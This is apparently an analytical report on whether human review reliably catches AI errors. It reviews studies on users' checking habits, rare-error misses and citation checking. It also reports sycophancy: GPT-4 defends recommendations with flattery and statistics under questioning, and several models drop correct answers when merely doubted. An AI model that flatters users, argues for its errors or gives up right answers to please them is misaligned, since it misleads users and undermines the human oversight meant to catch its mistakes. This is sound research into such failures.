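Policymakers often want a person in the loop as a last line of defense against AI failures. As Schoeffer and colleagues observe, this assumes that the person can correct the failures when they occur. Written out in full, the argument that competent users prevent over-reliance has three premises:

1. Users check AI output where errors matter.
2. Their checks find the errors.
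3. Training can teach the skill and the habit of checking.

Therefore, competent users keep AI errors out of finished analysis.

The first two premises would be enough for users who are already competent. The third turns the argument into a policy, since a company or government can count on competence only if it knows how to produce it. "Competent" also has to mean something other than "catches errors", such as having passed a test or finished a course. Otherwise the conclusion is true by definition, which is the problem with Dakan and Feller's definition of discernment. The conclusion is also too strong, because no safeguard catches everything. A fairer version is that competent users remove most of the serious errors, and clearly more than other users would.

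Under the first premise, the manager doesn't need to check the population figure. The premise would be false if trained or experienced users regularly left decisive claims unchecked. The best evidence is a record of which sources people open and which calculations they redo at work, since they may overestimate how often they check. A user can also check everything that seems to matter and still overlook the subsidy's end date.

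Planted errors can test the second premise. If competent people have the sources and enough time but still miss most of the mistakes, the premise fails no matter how diligent they are. The premise may also hold for some claims and fail for others. As *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) puts it, "A check requires the knowledge to make it", so the same manager can satisfy the premise for the growth rate but not for the subsidy. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that noticing a plausible mistake is harder than not making it.

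The third premise is that a course can teach both the skill of checking AI output and the habit of doing it, but a course could teach one without the other. Better scores on a test with planted errors would show the skill, but only people's behavior at work weeks later would show the habit. A randomized trial would refute the premise if the trained group was no better than the untrained group at telling wrong claims from right ones. *Ascertaining Learning* raises a longer-term worry that the competence needed to oversee AI is the one that studying with AI is least likely to build. If so, people who can check AI output well could become scarcer even while the courses work.

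### A simple model of remaining errors

Each premise could be partly true. A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, gives the combined effect of the first two:

errors remaining = errors × (1 − share of claims checked × share of checked errors found)

The cargo-bike report has four errors. If the manager checks half of the claims and finds 60% of the errors among them, an average of 4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 errors remain. The two shares multiply, so the review removes only 30% of the errors on average. Even a manager who checks 80% of the claims and finds 80% of the errors in them misses more than a third of all the errors on average.

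The 60% may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At 30%, an average of 3.4 of the four errors would remain in the manager's report.

Suppose a better model makes only one error in the same report, and the manager relaxes and checks a tenth of the claims, with a 40% chance of catching any error among them.

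| | Errors in the draft | Claims checked | Checked errors found | Errors remaining | Share removed by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 4 | 50% | 60% | 2.8 | 30% |
| Better model, lighter review | 1 | 10% | 40% | 0.96 | 4% |
| Better model, same review | 1 | 50% | 60% | 0.7 | 30% |

The company ends up with about a third as many errors, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the model. Review used to remove more than one error per report and now removes one error in every 25 reports. Someone who looked only at the finished reports could easily credit the improvement to the manager's competence.

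Errors also differ in how much they cost. By the manager's ranking of claims, the four errors would cost €500,000, €60,000, €40,000 and €30,000, or €630,000 in total if the costs add up. With 70% of them surviving on average, the expected loss from the current model's report is €441,000. If the better model's single error is the one about the subsidy, the expected loss is €480,000 (96% of €500,000). The company would then have fewer errors but a slightly larger expected loss. This result assumes that the worst error is the one that remains, which is pessimistic but plausible, since the subsidy error was the hardest of the four to notice.

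The number of errors also depends on the number of reports. If the better model makes reports so cheap that the company orders three instead of one, the three will contain 2.88 errors in total, slightly more than the single report did before. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example, in which AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

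### Why review may weaken as models improve

The lighter review of the better model is an assumption, but there are several reasons to expect it, including motivation. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people reviewing consistently rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer has to check every report carefully, even though almost all are fine. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, because an organization may rationally give up on human review even when people and AI together would do the best work.

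Checking less can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to search an AI's draft for a serious error. A longer search is less likely to miss the error, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and takes up 600 minutes of other people's time if missed. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ 590).

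If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best search lasts about 12 minutes. If a better model reduces that to 1%, the best search lasts less than one minute. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error. Within this range, the better model saves time but does not improve the finished work, because the worker cuts back on checking just enough to offset the lower error rate in the drafts. This result is bleaker than in the cargo-bike illustration, where quality did improve.

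Lijo's worker knows how often the AI is wrong, and the results change considerably for a worker who doesn't. One who believes that the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes per draft but let through ten times as many errors. Including the time others spend dealing with those errors, the mistaken belief loses about 34 minutes per draft. Believing that the AI errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven. Learning that checking is unnecessary also takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

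These figures follow from Lijo's assumptions, one of which probably makes real workers look more diligent than they are. The worker in the model counts the 600 minutes as their own lost time, but in many organizations somebody else has to deal with the error.

People also seem to get worse at spotting something as it becomes rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the one-in-ten result worse, because a majority vote magnifies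 a mistake that most people make.

The cargo-bike report also has an error rate of one in ten claims, which would fall to one in 40 with the better model. Sorting cells by eye is very different from checking a market report, so the 51.1% figure doesn't apply here, but the effect might run in the same direction. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognize. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as AI becomes more capable, its output becomes more convincing and its mistakes harder to detect.

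### Checking the riskiest claims first

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find, and that the manager corrects each one properly and never "corrects" a true claim. It also assumes that every error is in a claim, though a fact missing from the report may not belong to any claim. Finally, it assumes that errors are no more likely in the claims the manager checks than in the rest, as if the manager had picked the claims at random.

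A manager who ranks the claims first can do better than that. The share of claims checked then gives way to the share of errors that lie in the checked claims:

errors remaining = errors × (1 − share of errors in the checked claims × share of those found)

| | Share of errors in the checked claims | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, half checked at random | 50% | 2.8 |
| Current model, half checked, good ranking | 75% | 2.2 |
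| Current model, half checked, perfect ranking | 100% | 1.6 |
| Current model, half checked, misleading ranking | 25% | 3.4 |
| Better model, a tenth checked at random | 10% | 0.96 |
| Better model, a tenth checked, perfect ranking | 100% | 0.6 |

Ranking makes the most difference when the manager checks few claims. With the better model, checking four well-chosen claims removes 40% of the errors instead of 4%. But when the errors are in smooth, plausible passages, a manager who checks whatever looks odd does worse than one who picks claims at random.

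An AI tool can rank its claims for checking if it states how confident it is in each one. Ahuja (2026) tested this in *The Checking Problem*, using four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. When a tool gave no confidence levels, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any of its output and had to check it all. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, a reviewer who started with the least confident items could stop after checking 49% of the items. The remaining errors stayed within a limit of 1% of items in 17 of 20 set-ups. Ahuja calculated these figures from the models' output and did not test human reviewers.

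The method works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In Ahuja's set, the task most like writing a market report was summarizing long public filings. On that task, the AI's stated confidence separated right claims from wrong ones barely better than chance, with a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. For such work, the manager has to rank the claims without the AI's help, using knowledge of the business and of what could make the plan fail.

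## Whether people check what AI gives them

The premise of the safeguard argument is that users check AI output where errors matter. Most of the available evidence on this is indirect, coming from chat logs, surveys, and experiments in which volunteers worked with an AI that was sometimes wrong.

### Checking in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measures how often Claude's users do what the 4 Ds recommend. Anthropic used the framework to define 24 behaviors, 11 of which are visible in a chat. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen outside the chat and include all those concerning responsible use of the output. The sample was 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Anthropic used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to check each conversation for each of the 11 behaviors.

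The most common behavior by far was iteration, or building on earlier answers to refine the work, which appeared in 85.7% of conversations. The three behaviors that involve judging what Claude produced were much rarer, and rarer still when Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for an output such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

| What the user did | All conversations | No artifact | Artifact | Difference in points |
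|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified context that Claude might be missing | 20.3% | 21.0% | 15.8% | −5.2 |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% | 16.2% | 13.0% | −3.1 |
| Checked facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 9.2% | 5.5% | −3.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Fact-checking fell the most in relative terms, by about 40%.

The low rates in the first column matter more than the drops. Fewer than one conversation in ten contained a visible fact-check, even when Claude produced no artifact. The premise is about the share of important claims that people check, but the index counts conversations of every kind, including many with no claim worth checking. It also misses checks made outside the chat, when users compare an answer with what they already know or look it up in another window. The sample covers a single product, and Anthropic expects that the users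 sampled were mostly early adopters already comfortable with AI.

### Why users question artifacts less

A polished document or a working app may look finished, so users may stop questioning it. Other figures in the index fit this explanation. Users clarified their goal in 64.0% of conversations with artifacts, compared with 49.3% of those without, and specified a format in 42.8%, compared with 28.3%. People who put this much effort into a request presumably care about the result, so indifference probably doesn't explain the drop.

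The tasks may also differ. Someone who wants a page layout has fewer facts to check than someone who wants a legal analysis, which could explain much of the drop in fact-checking. This difference explains the drop in identifying missing context less well, because an app can fail for lack of context just as a report can.

Users may also check artifacts where Anthropic can't see them do it, for example by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. About half of the experienced users Anthropic interviewed described checking against something external, which makes this explanation plausible. It fits code better than analysis, because running a program can reveal a fault in seconds and a market report can't be tested that way.

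The index combines documents with code and apps, so its figures can't separate these explanations. If questioning fell as much for documents as for code, running the code could not be the main reason. Researchers could learn more by giving people the same analysis either as a formatted report or as plain text in the chat, and counting how many question it. Without such a test, the drop is only weak evidence that polish makes people less critical.

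### Iteration and questioning

Users who iterated were also more critical. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with iteration, compared with 3.2% of those without, and identified missing context in 22.8%, compared with 5.7%. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and push back, but it describes the link as a correlation, and the data can't show that sending more follow-up messages makes people more critical.

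Difficult tasks could produce both behaviors. Someone who needs a market report will probably send more messages than someone who needs a birthday greeting, and will also find more to question. Anthropic raises this possibility in *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*. Longer conversations also give users more chances to show any behavior on the list. A single message may also count as both questioning and refining, such as when a manager tells Claude that the growth rate looks wrong and asks for a new version.

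The figures for artifacts are a further reason for doubt. Users iterated in 94.1% of conversations with artifacts and 84.5% of those without, yet they questioned Claude less in the conversations with artifacts. Users can evidently iterate more while questioning less, for instance when all their follow-ups are about layout. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to encourage a randomly chosen group of users to send more follow-ups, then see whether that group also questioned Claude more.

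### What workers report

Surveys can cover checking that happens outside the chat. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot. Each participant described three tasks they had done with AI, which gave the researchers 936 usable examples.

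Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of these, or 59%. The share in which they verified anything was probably lower, because critical thinking also included setting a clear goal and improving the request. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 described examining the sources it cited.

Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task. Each additional point halved the odds that they reported thinking critically about it. Confidence in their own abilities raised those odds, by about 30% for each additional point of confidence that they could do the task themselves and by about 36% for each additional point of confidence that they could evaluate the AI's answer.

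It can be reasonable for people to check an AI less when they trust it on the tasks it does well, because this saves their attention for the tasks where they need it. But if they trust it because it writes well, they leave errors in place. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the AI's answers were correct, so their survey can't show which kind of trust people had.

The reasons people gave support a modest version of the premise, that they check when they believe an error would have consequences. Avoiding a bad outcome motivated 116 participants. One, a pharmacist, used ChatGPT for a document about her professional development and double-checked it because she might otherwise be suspended. By contrast, 55 participants mentioned tasks too trivial to think about critically, and 83 described trusting or relying on the AI. People can misjudge which tasks are trivial, as Deloitte's team probably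 did with completing and formatting citations.

Participants also rated whether evaluating and quality-checking their work took more or less effort with AI than without it. It took less effort in 55% of the 764 ratings and more in 16%. AI may have made evaluation easier, or people may have done less of it. All these answers depend on participants' memory and on what they count as critical thinking.

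Larger surveys have included more direct questions about checking. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. That figure alone doesn't show how often they did this or whether the output mattered. For example, it could include an employee who checks every contract but not routine emails.

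### Cognitive surrender

Experiments, unlike surveys and chat logs, can control whether the AI is right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone who thinks of checking the answer can do so in seconds.

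In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven such problems. About two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT if they wanted to. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

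People without AI got 45.8% of the problems right. People with AI got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice. Those with AI were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of problems with wrong advice increased.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure may overstate how common it was. The AI's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and participants without AI got more than half of the problems wrong, so some of those who "followed" the AI would have given the same answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The researchers also inferred the lack of scrutiny from the answers, so someone who thought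 about the AI's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

Participants also had reason to follow the AI. If it was right on half of the problems, participants with access to it got about 51% right overall, slightly more than those without it. Those with access also had no reason to expect that someone had sabotaged it. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice. But even when deferring is sensible on average, people who do it still let individual errors through, and the safeguard argument depends on their catching those errors.

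Lack of time did not explain much of the failure to check in the second experiment, which had 485 participants. Some had 30 seconds per problem and others had no limit. When the AI they consulted was wrong, participants with the time limit followed it 72.3% of the time, and those without one followed it 74.6% of the time. Evidently, most people who had time to check the AI's answer either didn't check it or checked it unsuccessfully.

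Money and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group received $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. The other group received neither the incentives nor the feedback.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
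| Followed the AI's right answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the problem when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the problem when no AI was available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The group with incentives and feedback rejected more of the AI's wrong answers and accepted more of its right ones. This is encouraging because general distrust would have lowered both acceptance rates. The last row suggests that part of the improvement came from participants thinking harder about the problems, whether or not an AI was involved. Even with a reward for every right answer and immediate notice of every mistake, participants followed the AI's wrong answers more than half the time.

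The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters for applying the result at work, where an employer can reward accuracy but nobody can tell an analyst, after each claim in a market report, whether accepting it was right. If someone already knew, the analyst would not need to check the claim.

Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

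### When correcting an error takes effort

The second *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment on a task closer to office work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers in the United States check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had actually prepared the figures to control the errors. Some workers only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

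Workers who had to enter the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The two effects roughly offset each other. These workers were correct 68% of the time and the others 66%, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues accounted for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for rejecting a figure without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. That is risky when missing an error does far more harm than questioning a correct figure, as with the subsidy.

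The result also complicates the first premise, because a worker may have noticed an error and accepted it anyway to avoid looking up the right figure. If so, the person checking also has to be willing to act on what they find. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the figures and others correct them.

Most of the workers seem to have looked at the tables. They caught 82% of slips such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of the errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors where the figure didn't fit the definitions in the instructions, such as what counts as a company's total emissions. Since they caught most of the simpler errors, they probably missed these more from not understanding the definitions than from failing to check.

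A week earlier, about 1,200 of the workers had filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI. Those with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate. Skeptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Skepticism may have helped their accuracy partly because four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong.

Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. Shaw and Nave's participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately how they had done. The contrast is only weak evidence that feedback matters more than money, because the bonus was small, most workers could expect not to win it, and the tasks were very different.

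### When a check is worth its cost

Some of this neglect is reasonable, because checking takes time that people could spend on something else. A check is worth making when:

chance the claim is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the cargo-bike manager's time costs the company €60 an hour, and checking how long the subsidy lasts takes 30 minutes, or €30. As before, the manager puts the chance of an error at 10% and the loss at €500,000. If the check has a 60% chance of finding the error, it avoids an expected loss of €30,000 (0.1 × 0.6 × €500,000), a thousand times its cost.

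The report also mentions the year in which the retailers' association was founded. Looking it up takes five minutes, which costs €5. If the year has a 5% chance of being wrong, the check has a 90% chance of finding the error, and the mistake would cause about €100 worth of embarrassment, the check avoids an expected loss of €4.50. That is less than the check costs, so the manager should skip it. An observer who counted unchecked claims would record this sensible choice as a lapse.

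By the same formula, a check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above the check's cost divided by the product of the loss it could avoid and its chance of success. This threshold is about 5.6% for the founding year, so a slightly less reliable model would justify the check. For the subsidy it is 0.01%. Even if a better model reduced the chance of an error in the subsidy claim from 10% to 0.1%, a €30 check would still avoid an expected loss of €300. Better models therefore justify skipping more minor checks, but major checks remain worthwhile until models are extremely reliable.

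The calculation changes if the manager bears the cost of checking and the company bears the loss. Suppose the manager would have to check the draft in the evening, on personal time also valued at €60 an hour, and would lose a €400 bonus if the expansion failed. The check still costs €30 but now saves the manager only €24 on average (0.1 × 0.6 × €400). A selfish manager would skip it, even though it is worth €30,000 to the company. The premise that people check "where errors matter" is therefore ambiguous, because an error that matters a great deal to a company may matter very little to the person reading the draft.

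Few people do such sums, and the shortcuts they use can mislead them. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites research by Rakefet Ackerman, who found that the longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less confident they needed to be before giving an answer. A manager who has searched for the retailers' survey for 20 minutes may similarly lower their standards and decide that it probably exists, even though a long, fruitless search is evidence that the survey is invented.

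Fluent text can also make people underestimate the risk. According to *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, information that is easy to process can raise people's confidence in its accuracy, and more confident people put less effort into further thought. This may be one reason Claude's users question artifacts less.

### Why checkers relax when errors are rare

Epping and colleagues found with images of blood cells that people miss more of what is rare, and the same happens when people search a crowded scene. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

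A searcher who rarely finds anything learns that "nothing here" is almost always the right answer, and gives up on each image sooner. In further experiments published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, people searching for rare targets also raised fewer false alarms. They seem to have demanded stronger evidence before reporting a target, without becoming much worse at telling targets from other objects. That adjustment is dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with weapons and tumors.

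A higher miss rate can come with fewer misses in total. In 1,000 images, the volunteers would miss three of ten tools at the lowest frequency and 35 of 500 at the highest.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into the normal workload of a breast screening clinic, where very few women have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

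Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends beyond quick decisions. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group later used more realistic images of luggage and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Someone reading a market report can go back to an earlier page, so hasty responses should matter less. Giving up early could still matter a good deal, because the reader has to decide when to stop looking for problems with each claim.

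In their experiment with supposed AI output, Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures a worker saw were all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how workers handled the next seven. But three figures are very few compared with the hundreds of correct answers that a regular user of a good model sees. After those three, everyone faced the same proportion of errors, so the experiment tested the effect of first impressions but not of rare errors.

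In both experiments, the AI advice contained far more errors than most people encounter at work. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, and participants who learned of their mistakes became twice as likely to reject its wrong answers. An analyst whose assistant gets one claim in 40 wrong, and who rarely learns of the errors, has much less reason to stay alert. But an analyst may also have a client or a job at stake, which is more reason to check than the volunteers had.

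## Whether checking catches the errors

The safeguard argument's second premise is that people who check AI output find its errors. Users can check a growth rate with arithmetic, but for many other claims they either open the sources the AI cites or ask the AI whether it is right. Researchers have studied both checks, usually with questions whose answers they already knew, so they could count the errors users missed.

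### Reading the cited sources

Chanda and colleagues designed an experiment in which every participant had to check an AI assistant's answers against its sources. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and displays the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and its passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They had to rate whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own.

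With CORA, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse. But the cases in which CORA was wrong matter most for the second premise. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Finally right |
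|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. In all 31, the physician had been right before seeing CORA's answer. When both were wrong at first, reading the passages never led the physician to the right answer. Some of these physicians may have rejected CORA's answer and kept a different wrong one, so they may not all have over-relied on it. The result still fits the dependence argument, because the check worked only for physicians who already had the right answer.

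The physicians' ratings of the passages help explain which errors got through.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they found no support for it, but those who thought they had found support usually gave up a right answer for it.

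Reading sources can help catch errors. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supportive passage and 65.8% of the time otherwise, which implies 24 wrong answers in total. Treating a lack of support as a warning would have flagged 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) and 25 of the 168 right ones (15%), a d′ of about 1.1, which is well above chance. The other 11 wrong answers had a passage that most of the raters accepted as support.

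A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verified. The subsidy claim in the cargo-bike report could have the same problem if the assistant cited a ministry page that confirms the €1,000 but doesn't mention five years.

The figures on resistance to wrong advice come from groups of only 23 and 25 decisions, so they are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it. These ranges don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

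Chanda and colleagues also did not assign support at random, so the ratings may not have caused the decisions. A physician who was unsure of their first answer might have been more willing both to accept a passage as support and to switch answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to pair right and wrong answers at random with passages that support them, only match their topic, or contradict them. Some of the overall gain in accuracy may also have come from thinking about the question again, because every physician answered alone first and with CORA second.

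In some respects the experiment made checking easier than it is at work. The physicians had the passages in front of them, and the researchers used only questions for which CORA's search had rated its evidence sufficient. An analyst has to find the relevant paragraph in a long document, and may discover that the source doesn't exist. But the physicians couldn't consult other sources, which a careful analyst would do.

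### Questioning the AI

Asking the assistant to justify a claim is quicker than opening a source. In "GenAI as a Power Persuader", Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this. The consultants were using GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. (The abstract of a Harvard Business Review article by Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which may be the size of the larger experiment the 72 belonged to.)

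GPT-4 mostly held to its recommendation and added to its defense as the consultants pressed harder. At first it gave statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. When they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but didn't change the conclusion. Under further questioning, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply, it apologized for the confusion and suggested the user had not provided financial data.

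When a user questions an answer, an assistant may defend it with statistics, a behavior Randazzo and colleagues call "persuasion bombing". If this is common, questioning an assistant may leave a user more confident in a wrong answer than before. The defense also adds work, because every statistic in it is another claim to verify.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the study. Downes (2026), who writes about technology and learning, notes that it tested a model from 2023. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, and says that if he were a business student, he too might defend his approach against an expert's judgment. That doubt matters because defending a recommendation is a fault only if the recommendation is bad. A model that gives more reasons when asked for them may be doing what the user wanted.

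The study also had no comparison group of consultants randomly assigned to check GPT-4's work elsewhere instead of questioning GPT-4. The logs can therefore show how GPT-4 replied, but not how many consultants it persuaded to make a worse decision. They would be more informative if they showed whether GPT-4 defended its mistakes less firmly than its correct statements.

These objections don't undermine the argument in Ferrazzi and Smith's *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them* that a review inside the same conversation is no longer fully independent, because the model adapts its replies to the reviewer's doubts. This holds even if the model is right. Asking the same model again in the same conversation, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did to confirm his citations, is about the least independent check possible.

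### Models that give up right answers

Other models have the opposite problem and abandon a correct answer as soon as a user doubts it. This is an example of what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to defer to users at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models the same 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", with no argument or new information.

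| Model | Right at first | Right answers dropped after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers dropped after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro changed little in either case. When GPT-5.2 switched between a right and a wrong answer after "Are you sure?", it switched to the wrong one 72 times out of 78, while Gemini switched to the right one seven times out of nine. Whether a changed answer was a good sign therefore depended on the model.

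These models date from late 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also differ in how they respond to doubt. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (October 2026), Huang and Zhang reported on eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection so they could subtract the changes that occur merely because a model has to answer again. On some harder arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers without any objection.

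On questions about whether an action was morally wrong, the wording of the objection made a large difference. A user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently moved GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 percentage points, while one who mildly disputed the answer moved them by only five. Haiku 4.5 moved less for the stated opinion (13 points) than for the mild dispute (22 points). Opus 5 barely moved on these questions. Across ten of the models, how much a stated opinion moved a model was almost unrelated to how much a bare challenge did. A user who has learned how one assistant responds to one kind of doubt therefore can't assume that another assistant will respond the same way.

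Moral questions don't have an answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem when challenged. The share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite objections, and the large majority of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually switched answers without showing any work. When a user confidently stated the opposite answer, Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

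A user's arguments can also mislead a model. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven leading models by showing them counterarguments to answers they had gotten right. The models abandoned the right answer in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the model. They did so more often when told that the argument was their own.

Making models stick to every answer would also make them ignore valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer without new information from correcting a wrong one after seeing relevant evidence. A good model does only the second, but many older models did both. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tried to persuade models over three rounds that a particular answer was correct. GPT-4o gave up 51% of its right answers when the persuasion was misleading and corrected 85% of its wrong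 ones when the persuasion was sound. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 97% and 99%.

A user learns almost nothing from getting Llama 3.1 8B to agree, because it agrees with nearly everyone. The 85% and 99% figures are also less useful than they look, because the persuader supplied the right answer, which a manager who has to ask when the subsidy ended doesn't know.

### What a reply to a challenge can show

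The effect of challenging a model depends on two rates and on how accurate it was to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, describes a break-even rule for this, which amounts to:

change in accuracy = share wrong × correction rate − share right × rate of giving up right answers

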